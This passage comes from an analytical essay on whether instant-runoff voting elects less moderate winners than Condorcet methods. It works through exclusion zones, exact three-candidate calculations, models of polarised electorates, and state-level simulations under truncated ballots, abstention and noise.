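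Tomlinson and colleagues call an electorate hyper-polarised when more than a third of the voters are to the left of 1/4 and, by symmetry, more than a third are to the right of 3/4. They proved that IRV then works against moderates. For any $c$ below 1/2 with $F(c/2) \ge 1/3$, nobody between $c$ and $1-c$ can win if at least one candidate stands in each of $[0, c]$ and $[1-c, 1]$.

The proof resembles the earlier one, except that candidates near the ends now survive instead of moderates. Suppose only one candidate remains in $[0, c]$, while some moderates are still in the count. The nearest rival is to the right of $c$, so the midpoint between them is to the right of $c/2$, and the candidate gets more than a third of the vote. The last candidate in $[1-c, 1]$ gets more than a third for the same reason. That leaves less than a third for the moderates, so IRV eliminates them all and the winner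 comes from one of the two ends.

In the deep V, the smallest such $c$ is about 0.423. If one candidate stands at or below 0.423 and another at or above 0.577, nobody between them can win, however many centrists run. The reversal needs candidates on both sides. If nobody on the right runs, a centrist must win, because the last centrist left in the count has rivals only on her left and wins a majority by being nearer the median voter than any of them.

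The beta distributions are a convenient family of electorates for locating the threshold. The density of Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) is proportional to $[x(1-x)]^{\alpha-1}$. Voters are bunched at the centre when $\alpha$ is greater than 1, evenly spread when it equals 1, and concentrated at the ends when it is less than 1. At $\alpha = 1/2$ there is an exact formula for the share of voters to the left of $x$:

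$$F(x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(1/4) = \frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\pi}{6} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Beta(1/2, 1/2) is therefore exactly on the threshold. For $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, IRV still has an exclusion zone, which widens toward the whole line as $\alpha$ falls. The reversal begins below 1/2. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated 100,000 elections for each value of $\alpha$ they tested, drawing voters and candidates from the same distribution, and the IRV winners' positions agree with these bounds.

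Are real electorates that polarised? In a plain-language summary of the paper, Tomlinson and colleagues say that modern democracies probably are not, since more than a third of Americans identify as moderate. That is a reasonable argument if people who call themselves moderate are in the middle half of the line, because a hyper-polarised electorate has less than a third of its voters there. But it only rules out the reversal. The shallow V has 37.5% of its voters in the middle half, so it passes the same test, and yet IRV can elect a candidate at 0.1 over one at the exact median. Long before an electorate is hyper-polarised, the exclusion zone is too wide to offer centrists much protection. (How the average gap changes as polarisation rises is a further question, which the zones alone cannot answer.)

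### Against plurality

With at most four candidates and a symmetric electorate, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner. The exclusion zones help explain why this can fail with five candidates. In the earlier counterexample by Tomlinson and colleagues, the candidates are at about 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Plurality elects the centrist, but IRV eliminates her when three candidates remain. The candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 then tie in the last round, so the tie-break elects a candidate 0.3 from the median voter.

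Both are inside the zone, as they must be. The outermost candidates matter only because they take first-round votes from the candidates next to them, which lets the centrist lead under plurality. Without them, the race would have three candidates, and plurality would not elect the centrist either.

The zone also limits how much farther from the median an IRV winner can be than the plurality winner. With evenly spread voters, an IRV winner more than 1/3 from the median is the nearest candidate, so the plurality winner cannot be nearer. The difference is therefore at most 1/3. In the twelve-candidate example above, the plurality winner was 0.45 from the median even though another candidate was only 0.03 away. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated 100,000 elections for each of several field sizes, and the IRV winner was more extreme than the plurality winner only in fields of five or more candidates,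 consistent with the theorem.

### The average with three random candidates

These results describe the worst case, but we need the average to find the moderation gap. For three candidates, Tomlinson and colleagues derived the exact distribution of the winner's position, assuming that voters are spread evenly along the line and that candidates take positions on it independently and at random.

They fix one candidate at $x$ and treat the positions of the other two as a point in a square. For a given left-to-right order and a given order of elimination, the candidate at $x$ wins when a set of linear inequalities holds, so the points where that candidate wins form a polygon. The total area of these polygons is the probability that the candidate at $x$ wins. Multiplying it by three, because any of the three candidates could win, gives the density of the winner's position.

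The first piece of the density follows from the exclusion zones. A candidate at $x < 1/6$ wins only if both rivals are farther from the centre, so that neither is between $x$ and $1-x$. This has probability $(2x)^2$, so the density is $3(2x)^2 = 12x^2$. Closer to the centre, the formula is more complicated because a candidate can also win by a centre squeeze.

The paper gives the density but not the average distance from the centre, so the following is a calculation from the published density. We multiply the density $f(x)$ by the distance $1/2 - x$ and integrate over the left half of the line:

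| Winner's position $x$ | Density $f(x)$ | Integral of $(1/2 - x)f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | $12x^2$ | 12/1728 |
| 1/6 to 1/4 | $48x^2 - 12x + 1$ | 25/1728 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | $-48x^2 + 36x - 5$ | 41/1728 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | $-12x^2 + 12x - 1$ | 44/1728 |

The integrals add up to 122/1728, and the right half of the line contributes the same amount. The IRV winner's average distance from the centre is therefore

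$$2 \times \frac{122}{1728} = \frac{61}{432} \approx 0.141.$$

A Condorcet method elects the candidate nearest the centre. Each candidate's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the smallest of three such distances averages a quarter of the range, which is 1/8 or 0.125. The moderation gap is

$$\frac{61}{432} - \frac{1}{8} = \frac{7}{432} \approx 0.016, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{61/432}{1/8} - 1 = \frac{7}{54} \approx 13\%.$$

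With three random candidates and evenly spread voters, IRV winners are on average about 13% farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners, a difference of 1.6% of the length of the line.

We can also find out whether this comes from many small differences or a few large ones. The two rules disagree when the middle candidate is both the nearest to the centre and the one with the fewest first-place votes. If the candidates are at $L < M < R$, these conditions are

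$$L + M < 1 < M + R, \qquad R - L < L + M, \qquad R - L < 2 - M - R.$$

Integrating over all the positions that satisfy them gives a volume of 7/216. There are six ways to assign three candidates to the three positions, so the probability of a disagreement is 7/36, or 19%. Since the average gap is the share of elections in which the rules disagree times the average extra distance in those elections, the extra distance must average

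$$\frac{7/432}{7/36} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

So IRV and a Condorcet method elect the same person in four elections out of five. In the other fifth, the IRV winner is farther from the median voter by about 8% of the line. The two methods disagreed far more often in the earlier set-up, in two elections out of three, because it always put one candidate at the median with a rival on each side.

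Tomlinson and colleagues also derived the density for plurality, and the same calculation gives an average distance of 49/288:

| Rule | Average distance from the centre | Winners outside the middle two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.170 | 11.3% |
| IRV | 0.141 | 3.7% |
| Condorcet method | 0.125 | 3.7% |

IRV thus closes 64% of the gap between plurality and a Condorcet method. It elects a candidate from the two outer sixths of the line only when all three candidates are there, so it keeps such candidates out as well as a Condorcet method does. The entire remaining gap arises inside the exclusion zone, where Condorcet winners are more often within about 0.11 of the centre and IRV winners are more often between 0.11 and 0.33 away.

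The paper compares plurality and IRV by the variance of the winner's position, which here is the average squared distance from the centre and so gives more weight to extreme winners. The variance is 23/540 for plurality, which is 47% higher than the 25/864 for IRV. IRV's variance is 16% higher than the 1/40 for a Condorcet method.

The 13% figure applies only to three candidates. With $k$ random candidates, the Condorcet winner's average distance from the centre is $1/(2k+2)$, which falls to 0.1 with four candidates and 0.083 with five. The smallest exclusion zone for IRV remains the middle two-thirds however many candidates run, so a larger field tends to bring the Condorcet winner closer to the median voter but doesn't ensure the same under IRV.

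## Does polarisation among voters widen the gap?

Polarisation can affect a centrist's chances under IRV in two opposing ways. It can leave fewer voters near her, and she needs those voters to survive the early rounds. But the candidates come from the same electorate, and if they move outward along with the voters, they leave her a larger share of the middle. Which effect is larger depends on which voters move.

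In *Robust Electoral Competition* (2024), Atkinson and Ganz isolate the first effect by keeping three candidates fixed, one at the median and one on each side. In their first electorate, 40% of voters are moderates who rank the centrist first, 25% are liberals and 35% are conservatives. IRV eliminates the left candidate, and the centrist wins by 65 to 35. In their second electorate, 25% are moderates, 35% are liberals and 40% are conservatives. IRV eliminates the centrist, and the left candidate wins with 55% because most moderates lean left.

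### A centrist against two random partisans

In their earlier manuscript on polarisation, Atkinson and Ganz let the candidates change with the electorate. As before, the centrist M is fixed at the median, and L and R are drawn at random from the voters on either side. A Condorcet method always elects M, so with the median at 0, the moderation gap is the IRV winner's average distance from 0.

No voter on the right ranks L first, because M is always nearer. These voters choose between M and R, and they divide at the midpoint, R/2. Let $f$ be the density of voters on the right-hand side only, and $F$ the share of them between 0 and a given position. If R stands at $x$, a share $F(x/2)$ of the right-hand voters rank M first. Averaging over R's possible positions gives M's expected share of that side:

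$$\int_0^\infty f(x)\,F\!\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)dx.$$

This is the probability that a random candidate from the right is more than twice as far from the median as a random voter from the right. Because the candidate is also a random voter, the candidate is farther from the median only half the time, and more than twice as far less often than that. M's expected share is therefore below 50% for any electorate.

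Suppose that each side's voters are evenly spread between 0 and 1 unit from the median. Then $F(x/2) = x/2$, and M expects

$$\int_0^1 \frac{x}{2}\,dx = 25\%.$$

If every voter on both sides moves outward by 0.5, each side runs from 0.5 to 1.5. A partisan less than 1 from M then leaves M no votes on that side, because the midpoint between them falls short of the nearest voter. M's expected share drops to 6.25%. For any shift $b$ between 0 and 1, the expected share is $(1-b)^2/4$, which reaches zero when the voters move outward by 1.

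Her chance of winning falls faster. Let $m_L$ and $m_R$ be the shares of the left-hand and right-hand voters who rank M first. She avoids elimination if she has at least as many votes as one of her opponents, which means that

$$m_L + m_R + \max(m_L, m_R) \ge 1.$$

In the evenly spread example, this has probability $(1-3b)^2/3$ for shifts up to 1/3, and zero beyond that. The following table adds the winner's average distance, with and without M in the race. (Moving the two sides apart leaves nobody near the median, so L and R can tie in the last round. The calculation follows the manuscript in letting a median voter at 0 decide.)

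| Outward shift | M's expected first-place share | M's chance of winning | IRV winner's average distance | Average distance if M does not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 33% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 16% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 5% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 1/3 | 11% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A shift of 0.1 removes voters from only the middle 9% of the line, yet it halves M's chance of winning and doubles the gap. At a shift of 1/3, M still receives 11% of first-place votes on average but can no longer win. That shift is also the threshold for hyper-polarisation, beyond which IRV works against centrists.

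### Which voters move

Atkinson and Ganz call one side of an electorate more extreme than another if, at every distance from the centre, at least as many of its voters are farther out. Moving everyone outward satisfies this definition, but so do many other changes, and some of them help the centrist.

They give two examples that start from the evenly spread electorate. In one, half of the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 units from the median move to between 0.75 and 1. In the other, half of the voters between 0 and 0.5 move to between 0.5 and 1. The manuscript makes one change on each side of the same electorate, but the effects are easier to see if we make the same change on both sides:

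| Electorate | M's expected first-place share | M's chance of winning | IRV winner's average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 25% | 33% | 0.15 |
| Outer voters move farther out | 26.6% | 43% | 0.11 |
| Inner voters move out | 15.6% | 0 | 0.48 |

Nobody in these electorates is more than 1 unit from the median, so the midpoint between M and a partisan is never more than 0.5 units out. Voters beyond 0.5 always prefer their side's partisan to M, so M loses no votes if they become more extreme. M gains votes instead, because the more extreme partisans are drawn from these voters, and a more extreme partisan leaves M more of the voters inside 0.5.

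When voters within 0.5 of the centre move outward, M loses people she could have won. Her opponents also become more extreme, but not by enough to compensate. Even if both stand at the ends of the line, she gets only 25% of first-place votes, while they get 37.5% each.

Conversely, if the most extreme voters in the first example become more moderate, M's chance of winning falls from 43% to 33%, and the average winner moves away from the median. Atkinson and Ganz compare this with IRV's known failure of monotonicity, in which a candidate can lose by gaining support.

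Stretching the electorate has a third effect. Suppose every voter moves to twice their previous distance from the median. The candidates and the midpoints between them move out by the same factor, so every voter still ranks the candidates in the same order. M's vote share and chance of winning stay the same, but when she loses, the winner is twice as far from the median, so the absolute gap doubles. In a model where the Condorcet winner is not always exactly at the median, that winner's distance would double too, and the gap would stay the same as a percentage.

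(The manuscript says that raising the parameter $\mu$ of a log-normal electorate brings the outcome closer to the median. But raising $\mu$ multiplies every position by the same factor, so it is a pure stretch, and winners must end up farther away.)

Surveys are poorly suited to detecting a stretch in the distribution of voters. If a questionnaire's most extreme option is "very conservative", everyone who chooses it gets the same position on the scale, however conservative they are. A gap calculated from such a scale therefore reflects the shape of the electorate but not its true width.

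### From vote shares to victories

Atkinson and Ganz argue that when polarisation lowers M's expected first-place share, it must also lower her chance of winning. This is true when all the voters move outward by the same amount, $b$. Each possible pair of opponents in the old electorate then corresponds to the same two people in the new one. A partisan who was at $u$ is now at $u + b$, so the midpoint between that partisan and M has moved outward by only $b/2$. Because the voters have moved farther than the midpoint, M's share of that side falls from $F(u/2)$ to $F(u/2 - b/2)$.

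She therefore has no more votes than before against any pair of opponents, and neither of them has fewer. If IRV eliminated her before, it still does. When it does, the winner is also farther out than the same person was before the shift. So an outward shift cannot help M, and it always widens the gap. (The manuscript leaves out the $b/2$, which makes the two sides of its inequality identical, but its conclusion is correct.)

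The argument can fail for other kinds of polarisation, because M's average share doesn't determine how often she avoids elimination. Suppose that on each side, 40% of the voters are 1 unit from the median and 60% are 3 units away. A partisan from the near group wins every vote on that side, while a partisan from the far group loses the near group to M. M survives only if both her opponents come from the far groups, when she has 40% of first-place votes and they have 30% each. Her expected share is 0.6 × 40% = 24%, and her chance of winning is 0.6² = 36%.

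Now suppose some near voters move to the far group, making the split 35% to 65%. This electorate is more extreme by the manuscript's definition, and M's expected share falls to 0.65 × 35% = 22.75%. But her chance of winning rises to 0.65² = 42.25%. She gets fewer votes against two far opponents than before, but her 35% still beats their 32.5% each, and she meets such opponents more often. Since the winner is 1 unit from the median whenever M loses, the gap narrows from 0.64 to 0.58.

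That electorate is contrived, with its voters in four tight clusters. The manuscript's main example is more realistic. The voters on the right follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, cut off at 0, and the left is a mirror image. At $\mu = 0$, this is an ordinary bell curve. As $\mu$ rises, the electorate splits into two peaks with a widening valley between them. M's chance of winning, computed numerically, falls from about 48% at $\mu = 0$ to 34% at $\mu = 1$ and 10% at $\mu = 2$.

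The centrist's defeat also matters more as polarisation grows, because the nearer of the two partisans is on average 0.47 from the median at $\mu = 0$ and about 1.5 at $\mu = 2$. IRV thus elects the centrist most often when the alternatives are fairly moderate and least often when they are far from the median.

Polarisation also reduces IRV's advantage over plurality. Atkinson and Ganz assume that a centrist would not be a serious contender under plurality, since voters in a two-party system fear wasting their votes, so they compare IRV with a race between L and R alone. IRV can never do worse than that race, because if it eliminates M, the winner is the same partisan who would have won without her. IRV does considerably better in the bell-curve electorate, but its advantage shrinks as the peaks separate and disappears in a sufficiently polarised electorate.

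### When only one side moves

Polarisation need not be symmetric. Atkinson and Ganz cite research suggesting that Republicans have moved farther from the centre than Democrats. They find that if the right becomes more extreme while the left stays where it is, IRV favours the left.

The evenly spread electorate can again supply an example. Leave the left alone, and on the right move half of the voters between 0 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1. The results change as follows:

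| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected first-place share, before | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Expected first-place share, after | 37.5% | 20.3% | 42.2% |
| Chance of winning, before | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of winning, after | 59% | 16% | 26% |

R gains first-place votes but wins less often. The extra votes come from M, so IRV is more likely to eliminate her. L and R then meet in the final round, where the median voter decides, and R is usually farther from that voter than L is.

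L also has less need to be moderate. An L far from the median loses votes on the left to M, which previously risked elimination. M now gets so few votes on the right that L can outlast her from farther out. The average left-wing winner moves from 0.22 to 0.34 units from the median, although no voter on the left has moved. The average position of all winners shifts from 0 to 0.11 units to the left.

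Atkinson and Ganz infer from this that IRV may favour Democrats over Republicans, if Republican voters are more polarised. But much of the advantage would exist without IRV. In a two-candidate race in the same electorate, L would beat R 62.5% of the time. Adding M under IRV lowers L's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points and R's by about 12. A Condorcet method would elect M every time and so favour neither party, though only because the model always includes a candidate at the exact median.

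### Have American voters moved this way?

In theory, polarisation usually widens the gap if it empties the centre, and can narrow it if only the fringes move. Atkinson and Ganz believe the American centre is emptying. They cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Republicans more conservative than the median Democrat rose from 64% to 95% between 1994 and 2017, while the share of Democrats more liberal than the median Republican rose from 70% to 97%.

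These figures show that the parties have moved apart, but not necessarily that voters have. If conservative Democrats became Republicans and liberal Republicans became Democrats, both percentages would rise even if nobody changed their views. The distribution of voters along the line, which is what matters for a centrist's chances under IRV, would stay the same. The same manuscript cites estimates of individual voters' positions that show two clear peaks, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on party membership.

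Atkinson and Ganz also point to congressional districts. They plot the average ideology of each district's voters and find a single peak in the Congress that began in 2009, but two in the one that began in 2023. They say the distribution used to resemble their unpolarised electorate and now resembles their polarised one. But each district holds its own election, so to know how IRV would perform, we need the distribution of voters within each district. Those voters can form a single peak around their own median even when the country has one cluster of liberal districts and another of conservative districts.

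### Simulated elections in every state

*Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, which Atkinson and Ganz wrote with Foley, estimates that distribution for each state. It uses the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a survey that asks people which party they identify with and how strongly. McCune and colleagues describe how the simulations work. The line runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the answers divide it into five bins of equal width:

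| Answer | Position |
|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| Not so strong Democrat, or leans Democratic | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Neither party | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Not so strong Republican, or leans Republican | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Strong Republican | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The simulation gives each state 100,000 voters, divided among the bins in the proportions the survey found there and placed at random within each bin. For each election, it picks four of these voters as candidates, a number that matches Alaska's top-four system. Every voter ranks all four by distance. With this method, called citizen-candidate sampling, a polarised state gets polarised candidates. Unlike the 2023 model, it does not guarantee a candidate at the median.

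It isn't clear how many elections the simulations included. In a post about the draft on the Election Law Blog, Foley gives 250,000 for each state, while McCune and colleagues, who cite the published article, give 100,000. The number may have changed before publication. The difference hardly matters, because if the winners' distances have a standard deviation of about 0.1, the standard error of their average is about 0.0003 with 100,000 elections and 0.0002 with 250,000.

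Most of the resulting electorates have two peaks, with many of the voters in the two outermost bins. The exceptions tend to be states that one party dominates, such as Massachusetts and North Dakota. Foley's post uses the example of Arizona, where voters are concentrated toward the two ends. IRV winners there are on average much farther from the median than Condorcet winners.

Condorcet winners were closer to the median voter in every state, as Black's theorem requires, but Foley reports that the gap was much larger in the states with two peaks.

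To put numbers on this, we can use the simulations that McCune and colleagues ran under the same ideal conditions. They built their electorates from a different CES question, but they describe their percentages for four candidates and two-peaked electorates as largely in line with those of the 2024 article. The average distances from the median voter are:

| | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | Gap | Gap as a percentage |
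|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.008 | 14% |
| Alaska | 0.097 | 0.132 | 0.035 | 36% |
| Michigan | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.055 | 41% |
| All states | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.041 | 41% |

(Elsewhere they put Michigan's gap at 32%, but these two distances give 41%.)

Michigan's gap is almost seven times as large as Vermont's in absolute terms but only three times as large in percentage terms, because Michigan's Condorcet winners are also farther from the median.

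McCune and colleagues plotted the states by the average voter's distance from the centre of the line and the variance of voters' positions. The states with the largest percentage gaps, where IRV does worst, all had a high variance and an average near the centre, so their voters were both spread out and evenly balanced between the parties. These two conditions are hard to separate in these data. When one party dominates a state, the median voter tends to be one of its supporters, so a candidate near the median has plenty of voters close by. In an evenly balanced state with two peaks, the median voter is in the valley between them, where there are fewer voters. The contrast between two-peaked and single-peaked states is therefore partly a contrast between competitive and safe ones.

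### How much is due to polarisation?

A 41% gap is three times the 13% that we calculated for three random candidates and evenly spread voters. It would be natural to put the difference down to polarisation, but the simulations also have a fourth candidate. McCune and colleagues ran the same model with three candidates, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Three candidates | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | Plurality winner | Gap between IRV and Condorcet |
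|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread voters | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.170 | 0.016 (13%) |
| Alaska | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.016 (14%) |
| California | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.017 (15%) |
| South Carolina | 0.132 | 0.156 | 0.205 | 0.024 (18%) |
| Michigan | 0.158 | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.026 (16%) |

With three candidates, the gaps in these four states are only slightly larger in percentage terms than the gap with evenly spread voters. Alaska and California are almost identical to the even electorate on every measure. California's voters form two peaks, but two peaks don't necessarily put more people at the extremes than an even spread would. The variance of California voters' positions is about 0.08, compared with 0.083 for an even spread along a line of length 1.

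Adding a fourth candidate makes a much bigger difference. In Michigan, the gap goes from 16% to 41%, and in Alaska from 14% to 36%. Almost all of the increase comes from the Condorcet winners. In Michigan, their average distance falls from 0.158 to 0.134, because four candidates are more likely to include one near the median. The IRV winners' average distance rises slightly in Michigan, from 0.184 to 0.189, and falls slightly in Alaska, from 0.134 to 0.132. Under IRV, an extra candidate may be closer to the median than the others, but may also take first-place votes from the candidate who is closest.

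The headline figure of around 40% reflects the number of candidates at least as much as the polarisation of American voters. The effect of polarisation is clearer in the absolute gaps. With three candidates, the gap is 0.026 for Michigan, about 60% larger than the 0.016 for evenly spread voters.

The gap is larger in the state simulations than with three random candidates and evenly spread voters, and this seems to be mainly because the rules disagree more often, and only a little because their disagreements are larger. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, IRV elected the Condorcet winner in only 60% of simulated elections, according to a passage quoted by Hill (2025) in *Shaky political “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting*. If the rules disagree in 40% of elections and the average gap is about 0.04, the IRV winner is about 0.10 farther from the median when they disagree. This figure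 is rough because the 60% and the 0.04 come from different simulations. With three random candidates and evenly spread voters, the rules disagreed in 19% of elections, and the average gap in those elections was 0.083.

Hill sees the 60% figure as proof that the model is detached from reality, because IRV has elected the Condorcet winner in about 99% of actual elections. He also calls it far-fetched to choose candidates at random and rank them by partisanship scores. The discrepancy between 60% and 99% is a serious problem for predicting how often IRV will fail to elect the Condorcet winner. It matters less for comparing one simulated state with another, as long as the model's errors are similar in both.

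Hill also writes that the study found that IRV increases polarisation, but the study does not claim this, at least by comparison with plurality. Its abstract compares IRV with other ways of counting ranked ballots. Undercurrent Events reports in *A Methodological Audit of Hill & Haughey's "Shaky Political Science Misses Mark"* that, in electorates with low polarisation, the study scored IRV at 0.517 and plurality at 0.374 on a measure of centripetal force (higher is better). Neither writer is neutral, since Hill co-founded FairVote and Undercurrent Events is one of the people Hill criticises.

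The three-candidate results agree with the reply and extend its point to more polarised states. In all four states, IRV winners are closer to the median than plurality winners. IRV closes 62% to 67% of the distance between plurality and a Condorcet method, compared with 64% when voters are evenly spread. In a state like Michigan, the gap between IRV and a Condorcet method grows, but plurality winners also become more extreme, so the case for IRV over plurality doesn't obviously weaken.

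### Is a strong partisan an extremist?

All of the state results in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* depend on treating the strength of a person's party identification as a position on the left–right line. McCune and colleagues doubt that the two are the same. Someone on the far left may think the Democrats too moderate and so identify as a weak Democrat or with neither party, and the simulation would then place them near the centre. The same might happen to a right-wing libertarian who chooses neither party. Conversely, a person with moderate views can be a strong Democrat out of loyalty or family tradition, and the simulation would place them at the far left.

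Suppose, for example, that each side has 30% of a state's voters as strong partisans and 15% as weaker ones, and that the remaining 10% identify with neither party. Three candidates stand at −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The centrist gets the voters between −0.2 and 0.2. With the five bins above, these are the 10% who identify with neither party and half of the weaker partisans, or 25% in all. Her opponents get 37.5% each, so IRV eliminates her.

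Now suppose that strong partisans are actually spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 units from the centre on their own side, while weaker partisans are still between 0.1 and 0.3. A quarter of the strong partisans are now within 0.2 of the centre, which adds 15 percentage points to the centrist's share. She has 40%, her opponents have 30% each, and she wins. The survey answers and the candidates' positions are the same in both cases.

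 (If the weaker partisans spread out to 0.5 as well, she has 32.5% to her opponents' 33.75% each, and narrowly loses.)

McCune and colleagues prefer a CES question that asks people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Few people choose "somewhat liberal" or "somewhat conservative", so most states have three peaks on this scale: liberals, the middle of the road, and conservatives. The party question doesn't show the middle group because many people in it identify with a party.

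They created the two-peaked electorates behind the state gaps above by taking people who had called themselves middle of the road and moving those who identified with a party, or leaned toward one, to that party's side of the line. Party identification has again emptied the centre in these electorates, so the close match with *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* is not independent evidence that the centre is empty.

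## Does the gap survive incomplete ballots, abstention and misjudged positions?

The 41% gap comes from simulated elections in which everyone votes, ranks all four candidates and knows exactly where each one stands. Real voters don't always do all three, and in American IRV elections about a third of them rank only one candidate. McCune and colleagues therefore reran the state simulations with voters who leave candidates off their ballots, stay at home or misjudge where candidates stand. They concluded that the differences between IRV and Condorcet methods "largely disappear" under these conditions. Their results support this fairly well for elections with four candidates, but much less well for elections with three.

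### Six kinds of voter

The simulations use both of the team's electorates for each state and the District of Columbia. The trimodal electorate comes directly from the seven-point ideology question, and the bimodal one moves many people in the middle to their party's side. Each of the seven answers covers a seventh of the line from −0.5 to 0.5. Among those moved, strong partisans and people who only lean toward a party go to the "liberal" or "conservative" bin, while "not so strong" partisans go to the "somewhat liberal" or "somewhat conservative" one. Leaners therefore end up farther out than weak partisans, which seems backwards and may leave the centre emptier than it should be.

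Each election has 100,001 voters and, as before, draws its three or four candidates from them at random. The team ran 100,000 elections for every combination of state, electorate, number of candidates and kind of voter, which makes more than 120 million in all. Sampling error is negligible with so many elections, so any differences in the results come from the assumptions about voters:

| Model | What voters do | Basis for the numbers |
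|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Everyone votes, ranks every candidate and knows where they all stand | Same assumptions as *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* |
| Ideological truncation | Voters rank only candidates within 0.37 of them (three candidates) or 0.26 (four) | Gives roughly the bullet-vote rate of American elections |
| Random truncation | With three candidates, 35% cast bullet votes. With four, 34% cast bullet votes and 20% rank two candidates | Rates in American elections |
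| Abstention | People vote only if a candidate is within 0.14 of them | Gives turnout of 60–70% with three candidates, as in the 2024 presidential election |
| Noise | Each voter misplaces each candidate by a random amount, up to 0.14 in either direction | No data |
| Combined | Ideological truncation, abstention and noise together | As above |

The bullet-vote rates come from the team's collection of ranked ballots from about 4,000 elections, described in the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*. They agree with a separate count by FairVote. In *Rate of “Bullet Voting” Depends on Candidate Strength*, Otis and Zawora report that, as of 2021, a median of 68% of voters ranked more than one candidate, so the other 32% cast bullet votes.

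The noise model has the weakest basis. McCune and colleagues reasoned that a voter might mistake a somewhat conservative candidate for a centrist or a conservative, but not for a liberal. An error of 0.14 is about the width of one bin, and it changes about 35% of ballots in three-candidate elections and 55% in four-candidate elections. McCune and colleagues use "most realistic" as shorthand for the model that combines all three features, and they don't claim that it is closer to real elections than, say, ideological truncation alone.

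### Condorcet winners move outward

For four candidates and bimodal electorates, the average distances from the median voter across all states are:

| Model | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.041 (40.6%) |
| Ideological truncation | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.004 (2.8%) |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.023 (17.8%) |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.042 (30.0%) |
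| Noise | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.040 (39.6%) |
| Combined | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.010 (5.8%) |

Ideological truncation alone almost closes the gap by making Condorcet winners less moderate. Their average distance from the median rises by 0.043, while that of IRV winners rises by only 0.006. In the combined model, both kinds of winner are farther from the median than in the ideal model, and the increase is larger for Condorcet winners. These results suggest that a Condorcet method would be worse at electing moderates than the ideal model implies, not that IRV would be better at it. Parsons and Hutchinson (2025), whom McCune and colleagues cite, similarly argue that a Condorcet method may miss the "true" Condorcet winner when voters do not behave as the theory assumes.

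Abstention barely changes the gap in distance, which is 0.042 with abstention and 0.041 without it. The percentage gap falls from 41% to 30% only because the Condorcet winners, whose distance is the denominator, move outward.

### How short ballots defeat the centrist

The earlier example with L at 0.3, M at 0.5 and R at 0.75 shows how this happens. With evenly spread voters, the candidates get 40%, 22.5% and 37.5% of first-place votes, and IRV elects L even though M beats L by 60 to 40. Most of that 60% comes from R's supporters, who rank M second.

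Now suppose that a share $t$ of R's supporters rank only R. Their ballots no longer count in the comparison between M and L, so M beats L only if

$$v(M) + (1-t)\,v(R) > v(L), \qquad \text{or} \qquad t < \frac{1 - 2v(L)}{v(R)}.$$

In this example, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.375, or 53.3%. If more than 53.3% of R's supporters omit M, L beats her on the ballots. L also beats R, by 52.5 to 47.5 if M's supporters rank everyone, so L becomes the Condorcet winner and both rules elect L. The gap in this election falls from 0.2 to zero, although IRV elects the same candidate as before. If only 35% of R's supporters omit M, she still beats L, by 46.9 to 40.

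Fewer omissions are enough to defeat M when L is close to a majority. In an example Foley and Maskin use to show the advantage of a Condorcet method, Red has 45% of the first-place votes, Blue 30% and the centrist Purple 25%, so the formula gives a threshold of one third. If 35% of Blue's supporters cast bullet votes, which is an ordinary rate and the one in the random truncation model, Purple loses to Red by 44.5% to 45% and is no longer the Condorcet winner.

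The effect of incomplete ballots also depends on who leaves candidates off. Under random truncation, a centrist's supporters are as likely to cast bullet votes as anyone else. Under ideological truncation, the voters who omit her are mostly those far from the centre, whose lower rankings she needs. Her own supporters are close enough to the candidates on both sides that they tend to rank them, so her rivals receive more lower rankings from her supporters than she receives from theirs.

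### Why four candidates give a different answer from three

Ideological truncation has much less effect with three candidates. In bimodal electorates it narrows the gap from 0.020 to 0.013, or from 16% to 10%. Part of the reason is that the cut-off is 0.37 with three candidates and 0.26 with four.

The cut-offs differ because a larger field is more likely to include several candidates near a given voter. The model therefore produces the same share of bullet votes with four candidates only if voters are less willing to rank distant ones. Partisans then stop ranking centrists whom they would have ranked in a three-candidate race.

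In the example, with a cut-off of 0.37, only voters to the right of 0.87, about 35% of R's supporters, leave M off their ballots, and M beats L by 47 to 40. If a fourth candidate enters at 0.95 and the four-candidate cut-off of 0.26 applies, everyone to the right of 0.76 omits M, and L beats M by 40 to 36. IRV also elects L. M would still be the Condorcet winner if everyone ranked all four candidates, so M loses because of the shorter cut-off, not because of the fourth candidate.

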